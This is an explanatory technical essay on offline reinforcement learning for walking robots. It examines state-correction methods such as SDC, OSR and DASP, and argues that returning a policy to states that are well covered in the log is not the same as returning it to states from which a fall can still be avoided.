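# Why returning to dataset support is not the same as returning to safe states

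## What do "in the data" and "safe" mean?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed log of past behaviour, without letting it try anything out during training. The controller tends to behave badly in situations the log does not cover. One family of methods therefore trains it to steer back towards logged situations whenever it drifts away.

Suppose someone shoves a walking robot with a controller of this kind, and it lands with one leg out and its torso twisted, a posture that appears nowhere in its log. The controller, as trained, moves the robot towards postures that do appear there. But the log came from a robot that was still learning to walk, and many of the logged postures are from the last half-second before a fall. The robot can therefore fall even when the controller does exactly what its designers trained it to do.

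The shove is plausible. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher tested a policy for falling with less damage by pushing a real humanoid on the torso while it walked in place. That policy was not learned from a fixed log, but the disturbance is the same.

### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of steps. At each step the system is in a state (for the robot, its height, joint angles and velocities). The controller picks an action, such as a set of motor torques. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the controller receives a reward, which is a number such as the distance covered in that step. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state either an action or a probability for each action.

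The value of a state is the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. A walker that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 100. If it falls after 50 steps and earns nothing afterwards, its value is about 39.5. Many algorithms also estimate Q(s, a), the same sum when the first action is a and all later actions follow the policy. Both quantities depend on the policy, so the same posture can have a high value for a good walker and a low value for a clumsy one.

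### Learning from a log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which the learner gets a fixed set of records, each holding a state, an action, the next state and the reward, and must produce the best policy it can from them. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged actions. It may be a person, an older controller or a mixture, and the learner may not have this information.

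Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use a log, trains a policy to imitate the logged action in each logged state, and it assumes that an expert made the log. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that offline reinforcement learning can also use mediocre data. This is one of the method's main attractions, and it is also why its logs so often contain failures.

D4RL is a standard public collection of test logs, many of them from simulated robots. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how D4RL's makers produced each grade of log. The "expert" logs come from fully trained policies. The "medium-replay" logs hold the experience a policy stored while it was learning, up to the point where it reached a middling level of performance. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and the aim is to run as fast as possible without falling.

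Failure is common in the medium-replay data for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) reports 2,041 episodes in 402,000 steps. At most 402 episodes can have reached the 1,000-step limit, so at least 1,639, about four in five, stopped early. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an episode ends early when the hopper becomes "unhealthy", for example when its height leaves the allowed range, which usually means a fall. An extreme angle or velocity also counts, so some early stops may not be falls. The average episode lasts 197 steps, against 973 in the expert data.

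### Two ways of leaving the data

A learned policy can take actions or reach states outside its logged data, and these two kinds of departure cause harm at different times.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) action is one that the behaviour policy would never take in a given logged state. Such actions cause errors during training, when the learner adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The next state s′ comes from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the policy in training. If the log has no example of a′ in that state, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Some guesses are too high and some too low, and the policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to select the overestimated ones. A robot learning by trial and error would take the action, see the poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so the error goes uncorrected and passes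 into the next round of targets. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment on a simulated running cheetah in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues. Adding more data did not generally prevent the collapse.

An OOD state is one outside the log. It does no harm in training, Levine and colleagues note, because every update starts from a logged state and looks ahead to a logged next state. The harm comes in deployment, when the policy has to act in a state where it has had no training at all. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, trace such states to three sources:

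- OOD actions, which lead to places the behaviour policy never went.
- Chance, in the starting position or in how the world responds to a perfectly ordinary action.
- Outside disturbance, such as wind or a person getting in the way.

A robot can be outside the data before it has moved, because its starting state is random. In the simulated cheetah task, 17 numbers describe the starting state, and the simulator draws each at random between −0.1 and 0.1. Zhang, Shao and colleagues observe in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a D4RL log of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starting states. A new episode will very probably begin in a state the log does not include.

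Small departures can also grow. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation, under the generous assumption that every logged state is labeled with the best possible action. If the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the best available bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also collect labels in the states its own policy visits, the bound grows only as Hε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 1,000 steps, and ignoring constants, Hε is one mistake and H²ε is 1,000, or one at every step. These are worst cases. The bounds differ because one mistake takes the policy to an unfamiliar state, where its error rate is no longer one in a thousand and it may never get back to familiar states.

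State correction is therefore appealing. It trains the policy to move from OOD states back towards what Zhang, Shao and their co-authors call "familiar regions".

### Support and density

"Familiar" can mean that a state is in the dataset's support or that it has high density. The support is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the logging process visits with probability above zero. Density is how often it visits them. A posture that occurs once in a million steps is in the support but has very low density.

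Researchers have worked out the difference most fully for actions. A support constraint, in the strict form given by *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), forbids only actions to which the behaviour policy gives zero probability. A density constraint also requires the two policies to choose actions with similar frequencies. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ties the learned policy to the average quality of the dataset. It prevents the policy from always choosing good actions that are rare in the data, which a support constraint would allow. Their formal bound is loose, and at γ = 0.99 it is uninformative unless the two policies are within about half a percent of each other, but the direction of the argument seems right.

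Nobody can read the support for states directly off a finite log. Joint angles are continuous, so a robot almost never repeats a posture exactly, and a posture missing from the log may not have come up yet. Working definitions therefore use thresholds or distances. The 2025 paper counts an action as supported when its probability exceeds some small number, so its definition of support already depends partly on density. It also proves that small balls drawn around the logged actions in a given state approximate the true support, given enough samples. Halving the radius in a space of d dimensions multiplies the number of samples needed by at least 2ᵈ, which is 64 for six dimensions and more than 130,000 for the cheetah's 17 starting numbers.

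When a method treats a state as familiar, it usually means that the state is near logged states, or near many of them. This depends on counts and distances, not on reward or failure. In the hopper's medium-replay log, for example, the robot falls more than a thousand times, so the moments before a fall are about as well covered as anything else it did that often.

### Three senses of "safe"

The word "safe" is used even more loosely. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field's dominant principle as pessimism about actions outside the dataset, which keeps policies "safe and robust" when data are limited. In this sense, safety mostly means protection against bad value estimates. For robots that might fall over, researchers use the word in at least three other ways.

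The weakest meaning of "safe" is *not failing now*. A failure state is the bad outcome, such as a fall, a crash or a death, and every other state is safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe states this way, then adds that some of them lead inevitably to failure. For example, a robot that has tipped past its point of balance but has not yet fallen is in a safe state under this definition.

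In a stronger sense, a state is safe if the system can avoid failure forever from there. Control theorists call the set of all such states the system's viability kernel. A system inside the kernel can stay inside, but *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that once it leaves, it fails within finite time whatever the controller does.

A state outside the kernel that is not yet a failure is a dead-end. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives a toy example of a spaceship with states numbered 1 to 5, where 5 is a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, some action always keeps the ship from crashing. In state 4, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same division with a car approaching an obstacle. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it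 by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the obstacle it is in a dead-end, though it would look safe in a photograph. At 26 metres it is safe, provided the driver brakes at once.

A state is safe if *some* available policy can keep avoiding failure from it, even if a particular policy would not. A near miss is a logged passage that came close to failure but avoided it. If the driver at 26 metres brakes immediately and stops a metre short of the obstacle, the log records a near miss, and the stop proves that the position was not a dead-end. But a policy that returns to that position and brakes a tenth of a second later will hit the obstacle.

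Randomness makes it harder to separate safe states from unsafe ones. With strong enough gusts of wind, no posture guarantees that a robot will never fall. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) still requires that the system be able to avoid failure with probability one, while *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires only a high probability of avoiding it over a fixed number of steps. Under either requirement, a dead-end can still be defined strictly. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a condition in which a patient will die whatever the treatment. This leaves states between safe and dead-end, where even the best policy fails some of the time.

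The remaining sense is *expected cost within a budget*. Here the designer records harm as a cost, separate from reward, and requires that its expected sum over an episode stay below a limit B:

E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1} ] ≤ B

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations, because the cost sum has the same form as value. But it limits a policy's average cost, not the cost of any individual state. Suppose a crash costs 50 and the budget is 1. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred, and incurs no other cost, has an expected cost of 0.5, which is within the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Wang and Zhang (2026),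 in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out by setting the budget to zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy that meets that budget cannot incur a violation at any step.

Here, a logged posture is safe if the robot can still avoid falling after returning to it. Checking only that the robot has not fallen yet would count a posture from just before a fall as safe, and an average over episodes gives little information about any single posture. The table below therefore sorts the robot's states into rows by whether some policy can still keep it upright. State correction moves the robot from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, but moving towards the log does not by itself determine which row it ends up in.

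| | Familiar (in or near the log) | Unfamiliar (outside the log) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** (some policy can still avoid a fall) | An ordinary mid-stride posture that the log contains thousands of times | A wide, steady stance after a light push, which no logged run includes |
| **Unsafe** (a fall is now unavoidable) | A forward tip past the point of recovery, logged many times just before falls | A sideways topple after a hard shove, at an angle the log does not contain |

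## How do correction methods steer a policy back to logged states?

State correction happens during training. The training program slightly disturbs a logged state, predicts where the policy would go from there, and adjusts the policy so that it ends up in states more like those in the log. Once the robot is operating, only the trained policy runs, and no separate component checks whether the robot has left the logged states or steers it back. If the robot does return after a shove, it does so because of its training, and it moves toward whatever the training used as a target.

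The methods below are all value-blind, meaning that the target of the correction does not depend on how good the logged states are. Reward still has a place in each of them, in a separate part of the objective. (Mao and colleagues aim the correction itself at logged states of high estimated value, which makes theirs a different kind of method.)

### SDC: go where the log went next

Zhang and colleagues introduced State Deviation Correction (SDC) in 2022. SDC trains two models on the log. The dynamics model, M, predicts the next state from a state and an action. The state transition model, U, takes only a state and generates the sort of next state that followed it in the log. Because U receives no action, its output reflects what the behaviour policy tended to do.

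One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a logged state s and add a little noise to get ŝ = s + βε. Here ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and β is a small constant that sets the size of the disturbance.
2. Feed ŝ to the policy π, which returns an action â.
3. Feed ŝ and â to M, which predicts where that action leads. Call the result ŝ′.
4. Feed the undisturbed state s to U, which generates s̄′, a next state of the kind the log contains after s.
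5. Adjust the policy to bring ŝ′ closer to s̄′, leaving both models as they are.

Both models are probabilistic, so steps 3 and 4 each produce several samples (four, in the paper). SDC measures the gap between the two sets with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

The x's are the next states predicted by M, and the y's are the target states from U. The function k is a Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With one sample on each side, the formula reduces to 2 − 2k(x, y), which is 0 if the predicted state equals the target and close to 2 if it is far away.

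The policy's full task is then:

maximise E[ Q(s, a) ], subject to E[ MMD( M(ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), U(·|s) ) ] ≤ η

Here a is the policy's action in the logged state s, and η is a tolerance, set to 0.05. Reward enters only through Q, because the distance term just compares states with other states. Q comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method that lowers the estimates for actions the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the log.

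The noise, set by β, has to be moderate. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy gets no practice in unfamiliar states when β is very small. With a large β, the target is so far from any state the policy can reach in one step that it no longer guides the policy usefully.

SDC's target is therefore the state that came next in the log after a nearby state. That is a good target if the logged trajectory was heading somewhere safe. But suppose the log records a hopper falling, leaning 8 degrees forward at one step and 9 degrees at the next. If SDC disturbs the first posture to 8.2 degrees, the target is still about 9. An action that brought the hopper back to 7.5 degrees would leave it farther from the target than one that let it keep falling at the logged rate.

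The last record before a fall is worse, because its next state is the fall. In the hopper's medium-replay log, early stops, most of them presumably falls, make up about 0.4% of all records, and the steps leading up to them account for more.

Two features of SDC reduce this effect a little. First, U generates a range of next states, so if the log contains both recoveries and falls from a similar lean, both will appear among the targets in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. Second, the constraint applies to an average over the whole log, so a policy can miss the target badly in a few states if it stays close everywhere else. But neither feature favours recoveries, so if a lean ended in a fall nine times out of ten, the targets for it will mostly be falling states.

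### OSR: learn which action leads there

A dynamics model for a complicated robot has to predict every joint angle and velocity, and such models are hard to build. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by working backwards. Their method, Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), uses an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and returns the action that probably linked them:

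I(a | s, s′) = π_β(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, π_β)

This is Bayes' theorem. π_β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. The denominator is the probability of reaching s′ from s under the behaviour policy.

Suppose the behaviour policy picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. A leads to s′ with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The joint probability of choosing the action and reaching s′ is 0.09 for both, so the inverse model gives each a probability of one half. An action can get a high probability from the inverse model because it leads reliably to s′ or because it is common in the log.

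To cover unfamiliar states, the authors copy every record and add noise to its first state, much as SDC does. They leave the action and the next state alone, since the next state is the intended destination. A network learns to predict the action from the pair (s̃, s′), where s̃ is either the clean or the noisy version of the first state. The policy then learns to imitate that network by minimising

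L_sr = E[ KL( I(· | s̃, s′) ‖ π(· | s̃) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Minimizing it trains the policy to give high probability to the actions that the inverse model proposes.

Training on noisy records teaches the policy less about recovery than it seems to, because the target for a noisy record is still the action that the behaviour policy took from the clean state. The network therefore learns that this action is about right from nearby states too, but gets no examples of the different action that would cancel the disturbance. The difference hardly matters at the paper's noise levels, which are mostly between 0.001 and 0.005. It might matter after a large push, when the policy depends on how well the network generalises. Adding more noise does not solve the problem. In one of the paper's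 sensitivity tests, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the hopper's score from 113 to 17.

OSR steers the policy toward the same states as SDC. The OSR paper proves that, under some smoothness conditions, training with L_sr aligns the next states that the policy reaches from ŝ with those that the behaviour policy reached from s. The paper calls the two objectives equivalent, but the proof goes through a chain of upper and lower bounds, so "closely related" seems a safer reading. From a lean of 8.2 degrees, OSR teaches the hopper the action that took it from 8 degrees to 9.

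Reward again comes in separately. The policy minimises λL_sr − Q(s̃, a), where λ is a weight that the authors recommend setting between 0.5 and 1. (The paper prints Q with a plus sign. Taken literally, that would train the policy to seek low value, so it is presumably a slip.)

### OSR-v: raise the value of familiar outcomes

The same paper offers a variant, OSR-v, that puts the correction into the value estimates. It adds this term to the loss for Q, with a weight α:

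L_sr-v = E[ Q(s̃, â) − Q(s̃, â_tar) ]

Here â is the policy's current action and â_tar is the action the inverse model outputs. Minimising the term lowers the estimate for â and raises it for â_tar. The policy no longer has its own correction term and only maximises Q, which is now higher for actions that lead back into the data.

According to a second theorem, OSR-v has approximately the effect of raising the estimated values of the states that came next in the log and lowering those of the states the policy would reach. The paper describes the increase for logged states as deliberate overestimation. OSR-v raises these values regardless of what the states are worth. The approximation error depends on δ, which measures how much a small disturbance changes the behaviour policy's next states. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the error is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ at γ = 0.99. According to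 the paper, δ should be tiny at the noise levels it uses.

How large is the overestimate? The authors prove that on undisturbed data their term is identical to the one in CQL, and this makes a simple calculation possible. Suppose that Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and hold the reward-based target y = r + γQ(s′, a′) fixed. The loss then reaches its minimum at

Q(s, a) = y + (α/2) · (1 − π(a|s) / π_β(a|s))

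A logged action that the policy never takes gets a bonus of α/2. For the hopper, α = 5, so the bonus is 2.5 whether the action led to a clean stride or a fall. But y also includes the reward, and 2.5 is small compared with the value of 100 for a walker that never falls, so reward should still decide most comparisons on undisturbed states.

Disturbed states have less protection because OSR-v computes the reward-based error only on clean records. At a disturbed state ŝ, only the familiarity term trains Q directly. Reward can affect Q there only through the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

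### DASP: go anywhere the log visits often

SDC and both versions of OSR direct the policy to a particular next state. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is needlessly strict. In their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), any well-covered state will do:

maximise E[ log d(s′) ]

Here ŝ is the disturbed state in which the policy acts, s′ is the next state, and d(s′) is how often the behaviour policy visits s′, with later visits counting for less. Because of the logarithm, an outcome ten times as common as another scores 2.3 higher, whether both are common or rare.

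DASP estimates this density with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a state into a short code and then tries to rebuild the state from it. DASP's version has two encoders, one that reads the next state s′ and one that reads only the state and action that came before it. Training encourages accurate rebuilding, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution and pulls the two encoders' codes together.

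The result is a lower bound on log d(s′). Roughly, the network reconstructs common states well and rare ones badly, so reconstruction quality indicates density. The second encoder needs only a state and an action, so the same network can also predict where an action leads, without training a separate dynamics model.

The policy then has this objective:

maximise E[ Q(s, a) ] + α · E[ R(ŝ, â) ]

R(ŝ, â) is the estimated log density of the predicted next state, capped at a threshold τ. (The paper's formula uses a loss that is low when density is high, so it is missing a minus sign here too.) The weight α is 0.05 or 0.1 in the main experiments. Density above τ does not increase R, so a posture only has to be common enough to reach the cap. Without the cap, the correction would always steer the policy toward the most common posture in the log.

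DASP therefore targets any next state that the log covers densely enough, regardless of reward. This can help the leaning hopper. DASP doesn't favor the next state recorded in the log, so if upright postures within reach are denser than the 9-degree lean, it pulls the hopper up. The DASP paper attributes the method's good results on mediocre data to this flexibility. But if the log contains many falls and few recoveries, the densest posture within reach may well be the next stage of a fall. Once a posture just before a fall passes τ, it scores the same as one in mid-stride.

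### The word "safe" in these papers

Zhang and colleagues' phrase "familiar regions" is accurate. The later papers also call these regions safe. Jiang, Yao and Tan twice describe the states that OSR returns to as "in-sample(safe)", and they write in their ablation study that the inverse model guides the robot to "safer regions". The DASP paper's abstract describes a return to "in-distribution (safe) regions", and in the main text the paper measures an action's safety by the density of its outcome.

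Papers on methods other than state correction also equate closeness to the data with safety. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a penalty that grows as a policy moves away from dense data, and says this forces a return to "the safety of the data manifold" (the manifold is the region the data occupy). *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which includes tests on real medical data, restricts a policy to high-density areas "to ensure safe offline policies".

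Putting "safe" in brackets after "in-distribution" presents the claim that in-distribution states are safe as if it were a definition. The claim would be true for a log with no failures or dead-ends. Neither the OSR paper nor the DASP paper defines safety in any other way, so readers can't check the claim against a separate definition.

The DASP paper contains one experiment on this question. Jiang, Jiang and Tan took states from a dataset and generated two sets of actions for them, using a well-trained policy for "safe" outcomes and random choice for "unsafe" ones. They then scored the density of the resulting states, once with the simulator's true dynamics and once with DASP's predictions.

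For the hopper, the trained policy's actions scored 0.44 under the true dynamics, and the random actions scored 0.21. Under DASP's predictions, the scores were 0.47 and 0.19. The cheetah and the two-legged walker showed the same pattern, and no predicted score differed from the true one by more than 0.03. The paper's conclusion is that DASP can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

The experiment is decent evidence for the narrower claim that DASP's network predicts outcomes well enough to reproduce the density scores the real simulator would give, and that those scores are higher on average after competent actions than after random ones.

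The labels record whether an action was random or came from a trained policy. Nobody checked whether the robot fell or could still have avoided falling, so the labels are not evidence about safety. One random action in the middle of a steady stride is labeled unsafe, though it would rarely make a fall unavoidable. A trained policy's action is labeled safe even when the robot can no longer avoid falling.

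The setup also makes density and competence go together. The "safe" actions come from a policy trained on the medium-expert data, which middling and expert policies produced, so it contains mostly competent behaviour. D4RL also has logs from an untrained policy that moves more or less at random. A density model fitted to those logs would probably give random actions higher scores, without making the robot any safer. A test of whether density tracks safety would compare postures logged just before falls with rarely logged postures from which the robot recovered. If density tracked safety, the second group would score higher.

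### The case for going back anyway

The argument for returning a policy to logged states is stronger when it doesn't claim that those states are safe. In a densely logged state, the policy has had a lot of training, and its value estimates rest on many real outcomes. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns taking patients off machines that support the heart, notes that the density of the training data determines how reliable learned models are, and that their errors compound over several steps. Returning to the data replaces unknown risks with known ones. This is useful even when the known risks are considerable, because a policy can more easily avoid a bad outcome that it can predict.

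Zhang and colleagues test SDC in a small two-dimensional world with an obstacle between the start and the goal. Every logged route began at or below a certain height, and in the test the agent started slightly above it. Two methods that only keep the policy close to logged *actions* kept taking the actions most common in the log, and failed. SDC steered back to the logged routes and did far better. The example is convincing evidence that SDC helps an agent recover after leaving the logged routes, but it has little to do with danger, since the worst that can happen in this world is a small penalty for each step.

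The correction also works as intended for robots, at least some of the time. Jiang, Yao and Tan used a generative network to produce realistic but unfamiliar starting postures. The hopper recovered from these in 89% of cases with OSR and 39% with CQL, while the walker recovered in 32% and 13%, respectively.

Correction also has a limited range. The OSR paper reports that after 100 steps of random actions, the walker was too far from the data for OSR to bring it back. According to an appendix to the 2025 version of the DASP paper, every available action far from the data leads to a sparse region, so the density score gives no direction. Both limits concern distance from the data. The only comment on data quality is a remark in the OSR paper about scores, which may suffer on very noisy datasets such as the hopper's random log.

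The other part of the authors' case is that the policy keeps maximising estimated reward while it learns the correction. If a logged posture usually leads to a fall, Q should be low there, and the policy has a reason to do something else. This is a serious answer to the problem of bad targets. How well it works depends partly on where each method applies Q:

| Method | Where the correction points | States in which the policy maximises Q |
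|---|---|---|
| SDC | The log's next state after a nearby logged state | Logged states |
| OSR | The log's next state after a nearby logged state | Logged and disturbed states |
| OSR-v | The log's next state, through higher Q estimates | Logged and disturbed states |
| DASP | Any next state with enough density | Logged states |

SDC and DASP use Q to shape the policy's actions in logged states and the correction to shape its actions in disturbed states. OSR and OSR-v apply Q in both kinds of state. In all four methods, the reward data used to train Q comes only from clean records, so a low estimate for a dangerous recovery has to generalize from a nearby logged state.

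When the noise is around 0.001, it probably does, because a network can hardly behave differently in two states that close together. But for its tests with outside disturbances, DASP trains with noise of 0.05 on the cheetah and 0.07 on the walker, up to fifty times as much as in its standard tests. The further ŝ is from s, the less information Q provides about ŝ, and the more the policy's behavior there depends on the correction alone.

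When Q and the correction conflict, the outcome depends on their relative weight. Jiang, Jiang and Tan chose this weight, α, by trying values from 0.01 to 100 and keeping the one with the best score for each robot. At 100 the correction far outweighed the reward, and the cheetah's score fell from 70 to 52. Such a search selects the weight that earns the most reward on average. It would reject a weight that made the robot fall often enough to lower the score, but it doesn't separately check whether the robot can stay upright from the states it returns to.

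## How can familiar states be dangerous and unfamiliar ones safe?

In an invented example, a walking robot's log contains 100 episodes that pass through the same posture, s. In 30 episodes, the robot goes on to a steady walk, G, and never falls. In the other 70, it goes into a stumble, E. From E it falls 63 times and recovers 7 times, walking steadily after each recovery.

Now someone nudges the robot into a posture close to s that the log does not contain. A value-blind method such as SDC aims for what followed s in the log, which was G 30% of the time and E 70% of the time. If the trained policy reproduces that split and the robot then carries on as it did in the log, its chance of falling is:

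0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × (63/70) = 0.63

The robot is back among logged states, with the same risk as the robot that made the log.

The 63% figure depends on the policy being able to mix the two outcomes in the right proportions. Suppose instead that it must commit to one, and that SDC's similarity score between G and E is zero. SDC's mismatch measure, MMD², is then 1 + (0.7² + 0.3²) − 2p, where p is the share of the target that matches the policy's choice. Always going to G gives 0.98 and always going to E gives 0.18. The correction term alone therefore favours a policy that stumbles every time, even though logged behaviour from E ends in a fall nine times out of ten. SDC's reward term favours G, so a real robot would probably do better.

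### Three ways a return can do harm

The target can be the failure itself, as it is for the last record before a fall. This is the easiest problem to fix, because logs usually mark the steps where an episode failed and a programmer can remove those steps from the targets. But the correction will then steer towards the postures just before the fall, which may be no better.

Some of those postures are dead-ends. In each of the 63 falls the robot passed through at least one on its way to the ground, perhaps while still earning reward, and the log does not mark the moment. (Finding dead-ends therefore means comparing what happened after many similar records.)

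The target can also be a near miss, a state that is safe only for a policy that has learned how to recover from it. E may be such a state. The seven recoveries show that a robot can stumble into E and stay upright, but whether another robot can do the same depends on why those seven did.

Suppose the robot took a quick step forward in the seven recoveries and stiffened its legs in the other 63 episodes, and suppose the step caused the recoveries. Then E is recoverable. A policy that always takes the step never falls from E, so its risk from s drops from 63% to zero even if it still stumbles 70% of the time.

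Suppose instead that the robot did the same thing all 70 times, and avoided falling in seven cases because its foot happened to land on a patch with better grip. The log then contains no action that reliably prevents a fall. Unless some untried action works, the robot will fall from E at least nine times out of ten, whatever policy it follows. A few robots survive E, so it is not strictly a dead-end, but it isn't safe either. The robot's best option is to avoid E by going from s to G.

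These two explanations are harder to tell apart in a real log. If the choice of action made no difference, the chance that all seven recoveries would coincide with the seven quick steps would be about one in 1.2 billion, which rules out coincidence but not a common cause. In continuous data E is a cluster of similar postures, and perhaps the robot could take the quick step only when it was leaning less. If the smaller lean, rather than the step, prevented the fall, a policy that copies the step from a deeper lean will still fall. The step may also work only some of the time. If the robot tried it 20 times and recovered 7 times, a policy that always steps would still fall in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of episodes from s.

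Value-blind correction treats both cases the same. The reward part of these methods can do better when a different action caused the recoveries, because the quick step leads to more reward than stiffening. When luck caused them, reward doesn't favor any action at E and can help only earlier, at s.

### Density depends on when recording stops

DASP's target depends on how many records of each kind of state the log holds, so it does not copy the 30/70 split. Those counts depend on when the logging program stops recording.

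Suppose the program records 100 steps of every steady walk, including the seven walks that follow a recovery. After each fall, it may either keep recording for 200 steps while the robot lies on the floor or stop at once. The counts below exclude the few records of s and E.

| | Recording continues for 200 steps after a fall | Recording stops at the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen states | 63 × 200 = 12,600 | 63 |
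| Walking states | 37 × 100 = 3,700 | 3,700 |
| All states | 16,300 | 3,763 |
| Share that are fallen | 77% | 1.7% |

The robot, its policy and the number of falls are the same in both columns. DASP's definition of density gives later visits less weight, but at γ = 0.99 this only lowers the 77% to about 70%. The totals also understate the imbalance, because a robot lying still repeats nearly the same posture 200 times, while a walking robot spreads its records over a whole stride. The densest point in the left-hand log is therefore almost certainly a posture on the floor.

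SDC has a similar problem. Its objective averages over all logged states, so with the longer recording, 77% of its training examples start with the robot already down. In most of them, the target is also a state in which the robot is still down.

Fallen states can dominate the data used to train simulated bodies. *DeepMimic* (2018), which taught simulated characters to imitate motions such as walks and flips, ended an episode when the character's torso or head touched the ground. Without such a rule, the paper explains, early training data would consist mostly of a character "struggling on the ground in vain", and the network would use much of its capacity to model this. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals including a rat and a fruit fly, stops an episode when the body strays too far from the recorded motion, partly to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data. Both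 systems learn by trial and error, but an offline log, such as D4RL's medium-replay data, is often the stored experience of a system like these.

The cut-off is a design choice. According to *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), the default settings in Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, end an episode when the torso drops to 56% of its starting height for the hopper, 64% for the two-legged walker, and 71% for the humanoid. The paper's own standard rule uses 20%, and some of its robots train with no height cut-off. A hopper log made with the default will contain almost no postures below 56%. A 20% cut-off would make many crouched and collapsing postures familiar, but no safer.

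Stopping at the fall also leaves the steps leading up to it in the log. If each topple lasts 20 steps, the 63 falls add 1,260 records to the right-hand column, about a quarter of the new total. Many of these records are dead ends. The low figure of 1.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many logged states would make bad targets.

### Good behaviour can be rare

Judging states by their record counts can also discourage good behaviour. In the invented log, the way out of E appears in only seven episodes, so a method that favours common states provides little incentive to return there.

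Driving logs may have the same problem. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* that nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so the common behaviour there is also the safe one. When drivers join a highway, some merge quickly and safely, while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A policy that returns to the most common merging positions could easily end up merging badly.

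Singh and colleagues built a maze to study this kind of log. The logged policies visit every part of the maze equally often, so a state's density is unrelated to its quality. In the narrow hallways, the logged actions mostly lead towards the goal. In the wide rooms, they go in many directions because an agent can wander there without hitting a wall, and most are poor. Advantage-weighted regression and CQL, two standard methods that keep the policy near the logged actions, trained policies that copied this wandering and so got stuck in the rooms. When the researchers loosened the constraint, the policies hit walls in the hallways.

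The paper's method, ReDS, trains an additional policy to find actions that are common in the log but poor. It uses this policy to reweight the data, so that the learner can ignore the wandering in the rooms and still follow the log closely in the hallways. ReDS reached the goal 80% of the time. The experiment concerns constraints on actions, but the difficulty seems to apply to state correction too, because a policy whose targets are the log's next states will also learn to wander wherever the log does.

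The same paper finds that the standard D4RL logs lack this unevenness across parts of the task, so high scores on D4RL are weak evidence that a method would work on a log of merging drivers.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

An unfamiliar state, such as the wide, steady stance after a light push, can be harmless in itself, and a policy can often pass through one briefly without failing, even if it was never trained there. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a system that warns when a robot is about to fail at its task. One of the two signs it uses is several unfamiliar observations in a row. According to the paper, recent imitation-trained policies can often handle brief, mild departures from their training data, but consecutive departures are likely to produce compounding errors from which the policy cannot recover.

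That system learns what is familiar from a few successful runs and uses no failure data. An unfamiliar observation therefore differs from the observations in those runs, which makes it a more sensible warning sign than it would be if the data contained many falls.

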